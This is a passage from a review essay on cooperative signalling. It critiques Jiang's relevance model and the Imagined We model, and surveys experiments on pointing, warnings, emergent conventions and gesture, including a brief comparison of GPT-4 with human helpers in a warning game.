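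| Effect of type of hunter | F(2, 1485) = 9.60 | F(2, 2079) = 141.93 | F(2, 2079) = 41.73 |
| Relevance against additional observation | F(1, 998) = 8.88, p = 0.009 | F(1, 1398) = 109.88 | F(1, 1398) = 21.16 |
| Did the effect of hunter depend on what varied? | F(8, 1485) = 1.04, p = 0.407 | F(12, 2079) = 16.30 | F(12, 2079) = 9.13 |

Researchers can run a simulation as many times as they like, so even a small difference will eventually become statistically significant. The size of the effect is more informative. Setting aside the effect of moving costs, the 2021 figures imply that the type of hunter accounted for only about 1% of the variation in rewards. The corresponding figures for the later simulations are about 12% and 4%.

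In 2021, Jiang and colleagues claimed that the benefit of pointing disappeared completely when the cost of moving was very low or very high, and that this shows the model captures relevance. Their evidence is that the three hunters didn't differ significantly when moving cost 1 point (p = 0.850) or 9 points (p = 0.796). But if the benefit depended on cost, there should be an interaction between cost and type of hunter, and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.407). Rewards in a single game range from about −100 to 100, so with 100 games per hunter, a difference of 10 points at one cost could easily go undetected. The data are compatible with a benefit that disappears at very low and very high costs, but also with a modest benefit at every cost.

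The dissertation makes the claim harder to assess because, in describing the same experiment, Jiang first predicts that the reasoning hunter will do better at every cost level, then presents the lack of a difference at the lowest and highest levels as the expected result.

The later simulations give better evidence that pointing helps more when the hunter needs more help. The interactions were significant, and pointing gave the greatest advantage when the hunter's senses were least reliable. This makes sense because the guide always knew where the Wumpus was, so her points stayed informative even when the smells were uninformative.

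That also limits what the comparison with the additional observation can show. The comparison was meant to rule out the possibility that pointing helps just by giving the hunter more information. But the hunter with the additional observation got a second stench, while the reasoning hunter got a message from someone who knew the answer, so it isn't surprising that the reasoning hunter did better. A stricter test would compare the reasoning hunter with one who had agreed on a code with the guide in advance, or who had learned from practice what her points meant. This would show how much of the possible benefit the hunter and guide could achieve by reasoning alone.

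### What the model takes for granted

The branch calculation assumed that the signaller knew whether there was prey. At a sensitivity of 1, such a signaller would almost never stay silent if there were prey, so her silence should cut the young hunter's belief that there is prey from 5% to about 3 in a million. That drop is too large, because she might not have noticed the branch.

The 2021 paper gives a more general formula, in which the receiver averages over the beliefs the signaller might hold, but the simulations use the simple version with an all-knowing guide. The general formula changes the branch example considerably. Suppose he thinks there is only a 50% chance that she knows whether there is prey, and that otherwise she is as unsure as he was. An unsure signaller would see waiting as worth −0.45 and would point 39% of the time. A point now raises his belief to just 0.10, and waiting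 is barely worthwhile. If the chance that she knows is 40%, he should ignore her and walk on.

In the simulations, the guide also knew exactly what the hunter believed, because he always began with no idea where the Wumpus was and she saw everything he observed after that. People seldom have such a complete record of what someone else has seen. Later in the dissertation, Jiang relaxes this assumption and has a helper infer a player's goal from his movements.

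The model also assumes that the signaller means well. A rival who wanted the young hunter to waste his afternoon would point mostly when there was no prey. If the hunter mistook her for a friend, he would still raise his belief to 0.16 and wait. If he didn't know why she was pointing, he might reasonably treat the point as random and leave his belief at 0.05. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a lack of cooperative motivation may help explain why wild apes rarely point. The fetching experiment makes this less convincing as an explanation of why chimpanzees fail to understand points.

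The method also assumes that both agents use the same model. Jiang stresses that the guide and the hunter had no codebook and no training in what a point meant, but they ran matching programs, with the same payoffs, planning method and starting point for their reasoning. This match served a similar purpose to a codebook, because each could predict exactly how the other would reason. None of the simulations paired a hunter and guide who reasoned differently, which would have been a better test of whether the method could work between strangers.

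Sharing a model also keeps the calculation manageable. In a more general approach, called a communicative interactive POMDP, each agent models the other's whole mind, including the other's model of the first agent, and updates all of this with every message. Jiang argues that people can avoid most of this work because the task and their shared desire to help are already common ground.

Even with this simplification, the computer has to solve the hunter's planning problem repeatedly as it considers different signals. The largest board had nine tiles, and when Jiang added the gold bar, the program slowed so much that Jiang had to shrink the board to six. A forest has far more possible states than any of these boards, and a hunter has to interpret a point in about a second.

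Jiang thinks people may manage by planning in large steps, such as "go to the kitchen", and working out only what to do next. They can also correct mistakes as they go. If the young hunter walks on despite the point, his companion can see that he has misunderstood and grab his arm. In the 2021 game, by contrast, a wrong shot ended the hunt. No people took part in these simulations, so they show that reasoning about relevance can help, but not that anyone reasons this way. Jiang later tested the model on human participants.

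## How do people choose what to signal when they have one signal?

In the Wumpus simulations, the guide could point again each time the hunter smelled something, but people often have time for only one signal. When three opponents close in on a footballer running with the ball, a teammate can shout a warning about just one of them. *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a study of which warning people choose.

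### One warning, three monsters

In one game, a player crosses a 5 × 5 grid to reach a goal worth 100 points. He loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for walking into any of three monsters he cannot detect, but hitting a monster doesn't end the game. A helper can see all three monsters and may reveal one before the player sets off.

As in the hunting example, a warning's relevance is how much it would raise the player's average score, judged by what the helper knows.

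Suppose every shortest route to the goal takes 6 steps and goes through a gap in a wall, after which the player can take a left or a right branch. There is a monster in the gap, another in the left branch, and a third in a far corner. A clear route that avoids the gap takes 8 steps. If nobody warns him, the player always meets the monster in the gap and meets the one in the left branch half the time, so his average score is 100 − 6 − 100 − 50 = −56.

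| Monster she reveals | What he does | Average score | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far corner | Goes through the gap, then takes either branch | −56 | 0 |
| Left branch | Goes through the gap, then turns right | −6 | 50 |
| Gap | Takes the long way round | 92 | 148 |

Jiang and colleagues would call the monster in the left branch "blocked", because every shortest route to it passes through another monster. Revealing it helps the player somewhat, but he still walks into the monster in the gap, whereas revealing the one in the gap saves him from both. He will accept the longer route because, once he knows where one of the three monsters is, any unknown tile has only a 1 in 11 chance of containing another.

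The model converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. At the sensitivity that best fitted the participants (0.023), a helper would reveal the monster in the gap 88% of the time, the blocked one 9% and the one in the corner 3%.

### People as helpers

Twenty students played the helper on 14 handmade maps and their mirror images. Each student saw the full map beside a smaller one that showed what the player could see. After choosing a monster, the student rated how helpful the warning was and watched a computer-controlled player cross the grid. To predict routes realistically, Jiang and colleagues had also asked five people to cross the maps without monsters. The researchers built two habits into the model, a tendency to keep going in the same direction and a preference for steps towards the goal.

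On the seven maps where the best warning had a relevance above 40, the students chose it 81% of the time. On maps with a blocked monster, they chose the most relevant monster in 80% of trials and the blocked one in 17%. They rarely revealed monsters that were off every shortest path (4% of trials). They rated their warnings as more helpful when they picked the most relevant monster (6.9 out of 9, versus 6.0 otherwise).

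The model fit the other seven maps much worse. Across all 14, the students' choices matched the model's top-ranked option 58% of the time. If that figure and the 81% count choices in the same way, agreement on the other seven was about 36%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three monsters.

Some of this is expected, since the model predicts less agreement when less is at stake, and on three of the maps no warning was worth even 10 points. But on those maps the fitted model gives an out-of-the-way monster close to a 30% chance of being chosen, and the students hardly ever chose such monsters. They may have used a simpler rule, such as revealing a monster on the player's likely route.

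Eleven students described a strategy, and their descriptions fit that rule. Nine mentioned things like shortest paths and five described taking the player's point of view, but only one considered what would happen after the warning. Another student imagined a favourite route and revealed the first monster on it. In the example above, that rule also picks the monster in the gap, so choosing well on such a map doesn't prove that someone compared the alternatives. A better test would put the gap at the end of the route, where the first monster the player meets could be the blocked one.

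### People as players

In the second experiment, people were the players and a computer was the helper. Jiang and colleagues recruited 21 students and excluded one who had given every warning the lowest rating. The students averaged 54.6 points on trials when the computer revealed the most relevant monster and 42.9 on trials when it revealed the monster nearest the start.

The two rules picked the same monster on 10 of the 28 maps. On the other 18, the average score was 59.1 with the relevant warnings and 40.2 with the other rule's warnings. Since a collision loses 100 points, that difference amounts to about one fewer collision every five games. The students also rated the relevant warnings more helpful on those maps, though only by 5.7 to 5.0 on the nine-point scale.

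The nearest-monster rule is easy to beat because it ignores where the goal is. A helper that revealed the first monster on the player's likely route would be harder to beat, and several students had described a similar strategy.

The game also requires little interpretation, because a mark always means that there is a monster on that tile. A player who trusts the helper to reveal the worst danger could still infer from a warning about one branch that there is probably nothing worse elsewhere. The computer player in the first experiment did not make this inference and only treated the marked tile as dangerous.

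### GPT-4 as helper

Jiang and colleagues also gave the helper's task to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. They explained the rules in words and listed the coordinates of the start, the goal, the walls and the monsters. GPT-4's choices matched the students' 42% of the time, compared with 58% for the relevance model. On the seven maps where the best warning mattered most, GPT-4 matched the students 30% of the time and the relevance model 81%. GPT-4 avoided revealing out-of-the-way monsters on 13 of the 14 maps, but where one monster blocked another, it revealed the blocked one 75% of the time.

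GPT-4's explanations sounded much like the students'. It worked out a route for the player and named a monster on it, but didn't consider the other routes he might take. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text may fail to learn reasoning that people use but seldom put into words. That is plausible, but the students also had the advantage of seeing a map, while GPT-4 had only coordinates.

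The published percentages also imply, though the paper doesn't discuss it, that on the seven maps with less at stake GPT-4 matched the students about 54% of the time and the relevance model about 36%. The relevance model's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the maps where a good warning was worth the most.

Several generations of language models have appeared since GPT-4, so this result is mainly of historical interest. It still illustrates why a model's account of its strategy is poor evidence of how it chooses. Jiang and colleagues have published their data, so researchers can compare newer models with the same students.

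### Reasoning as a team

The helper in the monster game can only give warnings. In everyday life, a signaller could often deal with the problem herself, and the receiver can learn something from her choice to signal instead. Suppose a woman cries "The glass!" to a man sitting at her table. He grabs the glass near his elbow rather than the one beside her hand, because she would have caught that one herself.

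*Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* builds this inference into a model called the Imagined We. Each partner imagines a single mind that directs them both, and works out what it would have each of them do. This mind has beliefs, desires and intentions, but its beliefs include only common ground. Because each partner imagines the mind separately, their versions may differ slightly, and signals help to align them. *Intuitive Signaling Through an "Imagined We"* (Stacy, Zhao and colleagues) had earlier applied the idea to two existing psychology studies, and *Simplifying Group Communication* (Potter, Gao and Stacy, 2023) applied it to larger groups.

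The model is tested on a game in which several items lie on a grid, each with a colour and a shape. Only the signaller knows which item is the target. She can walk to it, name one of its features, or give up and score 0. If she names a feature, the receiver takes a turn. The team earns 8 points if either partner reaches the target and loses 1 point for every step. The signals are words, but like pointing gestures, they can fit several things at once.

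Suppose she says "red" when there are two red items, a circle 2 steps from her and 6 from him, and a square 9 steps from her and 3 from him. If the circle were the target, she would have fetched it herself without saying anything, because the team would score 6 points that way and only 2 if he went. He concludes that she means the square and fetches it, earning the team 5 points.

Now suppose he considers only the word. He will go to the square half the time, earning 5 points, and to the circle half the time, wasting 6. Saying "red" is then worth −0.5 on average, and walking to the square herself is worth −1. If "square" is just as ambiguous as "red", her best option is to give up.

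This is roughly what happened in simulations comparing the Imagined We with two simpler models. In the first, an adapted version of RSA, the signaller took the effort of walking into account, but the receiver interpreted only the words. In the second, a joint-utility model, the partners worked out who should fetch what, but the signaller picked a true feature at random. The analysis covered only games in which signalling was the best plan.

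With nine items on the grid, the Imagined We pairs earned 71.5% of the best possible score, the joint-utility pairs 19.4% and the RSA pairs 3.7%. The RSA signallers had mostly stopped signalling, while the joint-utility signallers always signalled, but their receivers often went to the wrong item. This comparison favours the Imagined We because the game rewards both choosing words well and dividing up the work, and each of the other two models lacks one of those abilities.

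A second set of simulations varied how many rounds the partners spent reasoning about each other. With six items and a barrier near the receiver, the simplest Imagined We pair earned 77.7% of the best possible score, while the most sophisticated RSA pair earned 50.0%. Working out who should do what seems to spare the partners much of the reasoning about each other's reasoning. Moving the barrier towards the signaller lowered the simplest Imagined We pair's score to 64.0%, because the receiver became responsible for more of the items, so a word could mean more things.

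More reasoning generally helped, but in both models the worst pairing was a sophisticated signaller with a receiver who took signals literally, because the signaller relied on inferences that the receiver didn't make.

### Moving a barrier

In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021) examined whether people follow these rules, as simulated partners are programmed to do. They recruited 28 students and analysed the choices of 21, excluding those who did not finish, did not take the task seriously or failed checks.

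Each student played the signaller on a grid with five items. Reaching the target earned 40 cents and each step cost 5 cents. The students believed the receiver was an intelligent partner, but it was a program. The target was always near the receiver, so the best plan was to signal.

A barrier stood near either the receiver or the signaller, and one item lay between the barrier's two possible positions. In one example, the target was a circle and the item in between was a purple circle. When the barrier was near the receiver, he would have had to walk around it to reach the purple circle. Reaching that item therefore became the signaller's job, and "circle" could mean only the target.

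In these simple trials, the students sent the best signal 91.4% of the time when the barrier was near the receiver and 77.1% when it was near the students. They also decided about 31% faster when it was near the receiver. In harder trials, even the best word fitted two of the items near the receiver, so the barrier alone didn't determine its meaning. The students sent the best signal 65.4% of the time with the barrier near the receiver and 62.6% with it near the students, which was not a significant difference, but they still decided about 15% faster when it was near the receiver.

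An RSA simulation showed the opposite trend. As the barrier moved from the signaller to the receiver, the simulated signaller's use of the best word fell from 17.5% to 0% in the simple trials and from 25.8% to 2.5% in the difficult ones. Its model of the receiver treated the purple circle and the target as equally plausible wherever the barrier was. Moving the barrier only increased the penalty if the receiver chose the purple circle, which made the word a worse option.

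Yun and colleagues conclude that people consider the team's total effort. They point out that the barrier never changed the receiver's path to the target, so a signaller who thought only about that path would have had no reason to change her signal. But the barrier did lengthen his path to the purple circle. A signaller who expected him to go to the nearest matching item would also have said "circle" more often, without considering how to divide the work.

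Grosse and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of infants by placing both objects at the same distance from the child. Adults could play a similar version in which only the signaller's distance from the items changes. The experiment also didn't test the numerical predictions of the Imagined We model, so it supports joint reasoning in general more than that model.

### Helping him or helping the team

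The signaller chooses signals to improve the receiver's outcome in the relevance model and the team's outcome in the Imagined We. These goals are equivalent in the monster game, because the helper can only signal and loses nothing by signalling. They differ when she could do the work herself.

Suppose a mechanic needs a wrench that is worth 8 points to him. It is 3 steps from him and 5 from his partner, and whoever walks loses 1 point per step. If she fetches it, he gains 8 and she loses 5, for a team total of 3. If she points and he fetches it, he gains 5 and she loses nothing, for a team total of 5. A partner who cared only about his outcome would fetch the wrench, but one who cared about the team's total would point.

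The two aims also give him different reasons to expect her to point. If he thinks she cares only about his outcome, he should take her pointing as a sign that she can't fetch the wrench. If he thinks she is acting for the team, her pointing may mean only that he is closer to the wrench.

Requests are easier to explain if people choose signals to improve the team's combined outcome, rather than the receiver's alone. A waiter gains nothing from walking to the bar, so a customer who points at her glass can't be doing it for his benefit. But her getting a drink does count towards their combined outcome.

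The relevance model works better when the receiver is mistaken and doesn't know that the signaller has noticed, because it starts from what the receiver actually believes. The imagined mind includes only what both partners know they share, so it has no obvious place for such a mistake.

### Helping someone against their wishes

A signaller who judges the receiver's actions by her own beliefs may push him towards something he doesn't want. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues based their model on paternalistic helping, in which a helper does what she thinks is good for someone even if he wants something else. In their talent-show example, a signaller feels a strong urge to stop her friend from performing because she expects him to embarrass himself. But he may know that he sings badly and want to perform anyway.

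Part of their answer is that the signaller's payoffs should always match the receiver's physical well-being. That would justify warning someone about a cracked cup, but the singer is in no physical danger. This rule also leaves the signaller to decide what the receiver's well-being requires.

They also observe that pointing changes only the receiver's mind. They use this to explain why models of physical help don't apply, but it also partly answers the charge of paternalism. If she points to the exit, he can look at it and still go on stage, whereas hiding his microphone would leave him less choice.

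This defence is weaker when he can't check what she tells him. The player in the monster game never sees the monsters before he meets them, so the helper has a lot of control over his route. One student regretted not being able to mark an empty square, because that would sometimes have been a better way to warn the player off a dangerous direction. The player would have thought there was a monster on that square, so the mark would have been a helpful lie. The relevance formula would reward such a lie, because it counts only what the player goes on to do.

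In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues model speakers who care about the listener's beliefs as well as his actions. Such a helper would have a reason not to mark the empty square, but she could still use true statements to steer him away from what he wants.

Whether a signal helps its receiver depends largely on whether the two agents disagree about facts or about values. If two hunters both want a deer and one knows there isn't one, the other will be glad of her warning once he understands it. But if a hiker prefers a steep path for its view and already knows it is steep, his companion has no mistake to correct. If she points him towards the valley, her signal looks relevant only because she gives the view no value. She could avoid this by judging his options using his preferences and her own knowledge of the facts.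 The mathematics allows this, but she would have to know what he prefers.

Children seem to give some weight to both what a recipient wants and what is good for them. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, Martin, Lin and Olson tested 100 five-year-olds. When a recipient asked for chocolate that would make them sick, the children were willing to give fruit snacks instead, but not carrots. They may have wanted a substitute the recipient would still enjoy.

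Adults don't always judge well what help someone else needs. According to Behavioral Scientist's *The Paradox of Helping*, people prefer to receive help that leaves them a choice but prefer to give help that doesn't. In the nine experiments in *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself*, the kind of help people chose depended partly on how they saw the recipient's mental capacities. A signaller who uses the relevance formula can make a similar error. If she underestimates what the receiver knows, she will expect him to act worse without her signal than he actually would, and so overestimate how much he needs her help.

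The Imagined We can be paternalistic even though it treats the partners as equals, because the plan with the best joint score can override what one partner wants. The nearer partner would have to fetch an item even if he was tired, unless his tiredness counted in the score. In the simulations, both partners want the same item and share every penalty, so neither can prefer a different plan.

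## How do strangers build signals without a shared code?

In the monster game, both players knew that a marked tile had a monster on it, but strangers often have no agreed signal to start from. Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016), in *Instantaneous Conventions*, retell how two Fuegian islanders met the explorer James Cook. The islanders stepped forward, displayed large sticks and threw them aside. Cook took this as a sign of peace, and soon they were all exchanging gifts and eating together on his ship.

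A story like this can't show how Cook worked out the meaning, and people tend to retell the encounters that ended well. Researchers therefore recreate the problem in the laboratory by giving two people a task that requires cooperation, taking away speech and writing, and watching what they use instead. Galantucci (2009) calls this experimental semiotics, the study of how new forms of communication emerge, rather than how people use a language they already have. Bohn, Kachel and Tomasello (2019) got children to convey meanings to a partner without speech simply by muting a video call.

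### Meeting in a room

Galantucci (2005), in *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, had ten pairs of adults play a video game from separate places. Each player moved a figure around four connected rooms but could see only the room it was in. To win a round, the players had to get both figures into the same room, moving each figure at most once. Players who didn't communicate could expect to win half the time. A win earned 2 points and a loss took away 4, so they would lose a point per round on average.

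The players could send each other marks with a stylus and pad. The marks faded quickly and drifted down the screen, which made letters and drawings too distorted to use. Nine pairs still reached the winning score, taking from 15 minutes to over two and a half hours, though one needed repeated help from the experimenter. Eight pairs later played for five minutes without the pad and five minutes with it, averaging −16.5 points without it and 22.5 with it.

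Most pairs learned what marks meant by using them. A player would see an unfamiliar mark, change rooms more or less at random and find her partner there. Later she would try the same mark and see where he went. Four pairs instead stopped playing and toured the rooms together, agreeing on a mark for each. They finished in 15 to 48 minutes, while every other successful pair took at least 80. However, the pairs that thought of touring may have been better at the game anyway.

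The pairs invented very different systems. Some numbered the rooms and drew as many lines as the room's number. One pair counted the corners of the picture on each room's floor, so three dashes meant the room with the triangle. Two pairs used only the mark's horizontal position on the screen, which showed whether a figure was on the left or right of the map but not whether it was at the top or bottom. They still won, by carefully timing their marks and moves so that each partner could respond to the other.

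In the pair that failed, one player used the same mark for the room he was in and the room he was about to enter. Most other pairs avoided this confusion by using the order of the marks. If a player sent two in quick succession, the first gave the current room and the second the destination.

### Showing that a movement is a signal

In the rooms game, a mark on the screen could hardly be anything but a message. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, point out that researchers in earlier experiments had nearly always made signals easier to recognise by deciding in advance which channel would carry messages, who would send them, or what form they could take. An article in The Psychologist notes that people face to face can usually tell from someone's gaze and body language that she means to communicate, and raises the question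 of whether they could manage without these cues.

In one two-player game, each player controls a stick man in a box divided into four coloured squares. Both players see both men move, but each sees only the colours in their own box. They score a point if they finish on the same colour. The colours change at random every round, but the two boxes always share at least one. A pair's final score is its longest run of successes, so lucky guesses don't help much. The players can communicate only through the movements they also use to get around.

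Seven of the first 12 pairs succeeded within about 40 minutes, with runs of 14 to 83. The other five never got past 7. Five of the successful pairs built their systems in roughly the same way:

1. Both players got into the habit of going straight to one colour, usually red, whenever they had it.
2. A player who had no red moved back and forth or in a loop, meaning something like "No red!"
3. Her partner noticed and chose another colour, even though he had red.
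4. After some trial and error, they settled on a second colour for these occasions, such as blue.
5. The odd movement came to mean "blue".
6. They then found it easy to agree on movements for the other two colours.

Going straight to red makes signals noticeable, though it is not itself a signal. If he expects her to walk directly to red, he has a reason to wonder why she is walking in circles.

To test how much this habit mattered, Scott-Phillips and colleagues ran 12 more pairs in a version where the colour that had just scored was never available to both players in the next round. All the systems from the first version would have worked equally well here, but only two pairs created one. The published test gives p = 0.035 for the difference between seven successes in the first version and two in the second. An exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 0.09.

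A second comparison provides stronger evidence. Across both versions, 17 pairs included someone who made repetitive movements that looked like attempts to signal. The partner caught on in all six pairs that already had a default colour, but in only three of the other 11. Pairs that settled on a default colour may have been better at coordinating in general, but the result also fits the players' own accounts.

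The default colour gave these players a starting point like those the formal models had to assume, such as the literal listener in RSA. The players also needed a way to reply, because neither could see which colours the other had. Suppose one player has only red and green, and the other has only blue and green. The first player goes to red and waits. The second has no red, so he makes the movement for green, and the first player goes there. Pairs that began answering each other like this earlier in the game tended to score higher.

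### One mark with opposite meanings

Those conventions took many rounds to develop. Misyak and colleagues studied whether people can create one immediately, and reverse it when the situation changes.

In one game, a signaller and a receiver try to collect bananas and avoid scorpions. There are three boxes, each containing a banana or a scorpion. The signaller can see inside the boxes, but only the receiver can open them. She puts one or two tokens on the boxes, and he then puts an axe on each box he wants to open. Shadows on the ground show how many bananas and scorpions there are, but not which boxes they are in. Both players can see the shadows unless a wall blocks the receiver's view.

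In the first experiment, 22 students played 64 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner. When there was one banana and one token, signallers put the token on the banana at least 95% of the time. The four layouts below all have two bananas and one scorpion. The last two columns show how often signallers marked the scorpion instead, in this experiment and in a second one without feedback.

| Layout | Tokens | Axes | Can he see the shadows? | Marked scorpion, live | Marked scorpion, no feedback |
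|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 2 | 2 | Yes | 2% | 0% |
| One token | 1 | 2 | Yes | 91% | 56% |
| Wall | 1 | 2 | No | 48% | 23% |
| One axe | 1 | 1 | Yes | 32% | 38% |

With two tokens, the signaller can mark both bananas. With only one, marking a banana would secure just that banana, but marking the scorpion tells the receiver to open the other two boxes. Marking the scorpion works only if he knows that there are two bananas. If a wall hides the shadows that would show him this, there could be two scorpions as far as he knows, and opening both unmarked boxes would be risky. When he has one axe, they can win only one banana. Either convention will get it as long as they both follow the same one, so it is not surprising that signallers were more divided in that case.

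Signallers and receivers both used the reversed meaning more than any other the first time they saw the one-token layout, and they did not use it significantly more later. So the partners weren't slowly learning the reversal from their mistakes.

A fixed code can't produce this behaviour. A token that always meant "open this box" couldn't also be used to mean "avoid this box", and one that always meant "avoid this box" would mislead players in the easy rounds. Simple association can't produce it either, because the practice rounds had one banana and one token, so anyone who had learned to associate tokens with bananas would have kept opening the marked box. A code that treated the whole layout as part of the signal could, but both players would have needed to know its entry for "one token, two axes, shadows visible" before that entry was first used, and nobody had taught it to them.

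Misyak and colleagues suggest that the players made a joint inference, each working out which convention would be most sensible for the pair, given what both knew they shared. This is close to the Imagined We. It also helps when more than one way of signalling is self-consistent, as the two hunters found, because players who both look for the convention that earns the pair most will arrive at the same one. Ordinary words can reverse their meaning in a similar way. For example, "dust" can mean adding fine particles to a cake or removing them from a trophy.

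The wall is the best test of whether signallers considered common ground, because the signaller can always see that there are two bananas. If she relied only on her own knowledge, she would mark the scorpion as often with the wall as without it. The rate fell from 91% without the wall to 48% with it, but about half the time signallers still used a signal that depended on something the receiver couldn't see.

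In the second experiment, 16 students placed tokens and 16 others interpreted them on a different day. Nobody was told how well they had done. Signallers still marked the scorpion more often in the one-token layout than in the others, so they didn't need feedback to reverse the token's meaning. Receivers opened both unmarked boxes 45% of the time.

The paper reports only how often people used each convention, but these figures allow a rough estimate of how often they succeeded. Receivers saw signals from randomly assigned signallers, so a mark on the scorpion would have reached someone who interpreted it correctly on about a quarter of trials (0.56 × 0.45). By comparison, opening two of the three boxes at random finds both bananas a third of the time. Without live play, then, many people thought of the reversal but couldn't count on a stranger to do the same.

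### Why gestures work better than noises

Outside these games, strangers can use gestures that resemble what they mean. Participants in such experiments also usually come from similar backgrounds, which may make agreement easier. Fay, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Gesture is the primary modality for language creation*, recruited 30 Australians and 30 people from Vanuatu, the latter mostly subsistence farmers with minimal contact with Western culture. Each person conveyed 18 basic words with only gestures and another 18 with only wordless sounds. Australian students then saw or heard the recordings and picked each meaning from a list of 16.

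A second experiment used a larger and harder vocabulary, and compared ten sighted Australians with ten who had severely impaired vision. Across both experiments, the students understood 61% of the gestures and 29% of the sounds, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. They understood Australians better than people from Vanuatu, but the advantage of gesture over sound was larger when the signaller was from Vanuatu.

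Fay and colleagues attribute this partly to different people making similar gestures for the same thing. People everywhere drink by raising a container to their mouths, so they tend to mime drinking similarly. The participants with impaired vision also did better with gestures than with sounds. Five of them had been blind from birth, so those five can hardly have learned their gestures by watching others. Practice could still explain some of the difference, because people gesture when they talk but seldom have to convey a word through wordless sounds.

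In *Creating a communication system from scratch*, Fay, Lister and colleagues (2014) had pairs of students play 12 games, swapping roles each time, in which they conveyed 18 recurring items such as "tired", "sleeping" and "fleeing". Pairs who gestured understood each other better than pairs who used sounds, and were more likely to end up using the same signs. Adding sounds to gestures didn't help, and it made communication about actions less successful. But *Iconicity can ground the creation of vocal symbols* argues that sounds resembling their meanings can develop into symbols much as gestures do.

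### Recognising a mime

A mime helps only if the receiver realises it is meant to communicate. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* quotes Tomasello's argument that a receiver who misses this intention will think the signaller is acting bizarrely, perhaps by trying to dig a hole in an unsuitable place. The players with the stick men likewise had to recognise a loop as a signal before they could ask what it meant.

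This could explain why children understood iconic gestures and chimpanzees didn't in an experiment by Bohn, Call and Tomasello. But the chimpanzees might instead have failed because they didn't pay attention to the details that make a mime resemble something. A mime achieves nothing directly, and according to the same review, apes without extensive practice with people tend to focus on what an action achieves and have difficulty imitating precise movements.

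Some apes seem to produce iconic gestures. *Gestural and symbolic development among apes and humans* describes a group of captive bonobos that used seven of them to position partners for mating. For example, one bonobo would move its hand and forearm across its body to get its partner to turn around. The partner may have seen that the gesture resembled the turn, or learned from experience what usually followed.

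### What repetition adds

Once a signal has worked, partners can usually make it shorter. Fay, Lister and colleagues describe a drawing game in which one pair first drew "theatre" with a stage, curtains, actors and an audience. By the sixth game, a line and two circles were enough. Drawings become simpler like this only when people draw for a partner who responds. When people draw the same thing repeatedly without a partner, their drawings become more complex. Signallers therefore seem to need evidence that someone has understood the longer version before they simplify it, and practice or boredom alone is not enough.

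Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, looked for the same process in physical work, where people can talk and gesture at once. They began with an online study of 49 pairs, in which one person typed instructions for building two towers out of virtual blocks. References to individual blocks fell from 7.3 per trial in the first round to 3.6 in the fourth, while references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. Vocabularies also diverged between pairs.

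In the main study, 20 pairs worked in separate rooms wearing augmented-reality headsets. The instructor saw a virtual tower of three Lego blocks and recorded a message. The builder heard the instructor's voice and saw a copy of her moving hands over his own table, then built the tower. The instructor then received a photograph of the result. The three towers, shaped like a C, an L and a tree, each appeared four times in different positions and orientations.

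Builders got 74% of the towers right in the first round and 98% in the fourth. Instructors used about 25 fewer words per trial with each round. In the first round, they tended to describe the blocks one by one and then say that the result looked like a C. Later they said "C" near the start. In the first round, 19 of the 20 builders placed blocks on the grid one at a time, but by the fourth, 11 of them put the whole tower together before placing it.

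Instructors mainly shortened their speech. They did not significantly change how they divided their time between gestures for blocks and gestures for whole towers. Maeda and colleagues didn't measure whether individual gestures became briefer, though they cite earlier research in which gestures became simpler with repeated use. In their own study, the more noticeable change was in how instructors combined speech and gesture. When describing where a block should go, eight instructors increasingly used vague words such as "here" and showed the position with their hands, while four gradually stopped gesturing. Instructors also increasingly used both speech and gesture to indicate the whole tower's position, which had changed since the previous round.

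Maeda and colleagues modelled these choices with an extended version of RSA. The instructor prefers messages with a high value of:

value = βᵢ × informativeness − βᵤ × effort of speaking − βₕ × effort of gesturing

Informativeness is calculated as in ordinary RSA, with the builder as the listener, and each β sets how much that term matters. The partners also have to agree on labels for five shapes, the three towers and two parts of towers. Five labels can be matched to five shapes in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. Both partners start out treating all 120 as equally likely and update by Bayes' rule after each success. Settling one label would leave 24 possibilities, and settling a second would leave 6. This may be why the players with the stick men found their last two colours so easy.

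In simulations, the instructions got shorter over four rounds, as they did in both studies. The model also reproduced the split between instructors who came to prefer gestures and those who came to prefer words. The fitted weight on gesturing effort fell from 9.2 to 3.1 for the first group, and the weight on speaking effort fell from 20.3 to 6.2 for the second. That match is weak evidence for the model, because Maeda and colleagues adjusted two weights to fit three proportions in each group's final round. The proportions add up to 1, so only two could vary independently, and a close match was likely whatever the instructors did. The model also takes the five shapes as given and doesn't explain how people come to see three blocks as a single thing or invent a gesture for it.

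Repetition makes signals quicker for partners to use but harder for anyone else to understand. Some pairs called the C-shaped tower "alligator" or "crocodile", which would mean nothing to a new builder. Artificial agents that learn to communicate by practising together can develop private codes in the same way.

Deaf children have created new gestural systems over years instead of minutes. Those whose hearing parents don't expose them to a sign language develop gestures for communicating at home, known as homesign. Fay, Lister and colleagues describe these systems as having the fundamental properties of human language. In Nicaragua, deaf children created a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language, after schools brought them together from the late 1970s. According to *Iconicity can ground the creation of vocal symbols*, gestural systems, including full sign languages, originate largely from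 iconic gestures that people make up spontaneously. *Multimodality and the origin of a novel communication system in face-to-face interaction* adds that homesign and emerging sign languages show how such communication can acquire systematic structure over time. Researchers can't vary the conditions as they can in a game, but these children had a real need to communicate. Those who came together at school also had to make themselves understood by many people, which would make a private joke like "alligator" less useful.

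## How can an action show what its maker wants?

A woman reaches towards one of two bottles that stand close together on a table. Before her hand arrives, the man opposite can often tell which one she wants and slide it closer. Her reach is a cue, like the reach for the dropped clothes peg that prompted eighteen-month-olds to help. It is also a signal if she exaggerates the movement so that he will know sooner.

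### Inferring a goal from part of a movement

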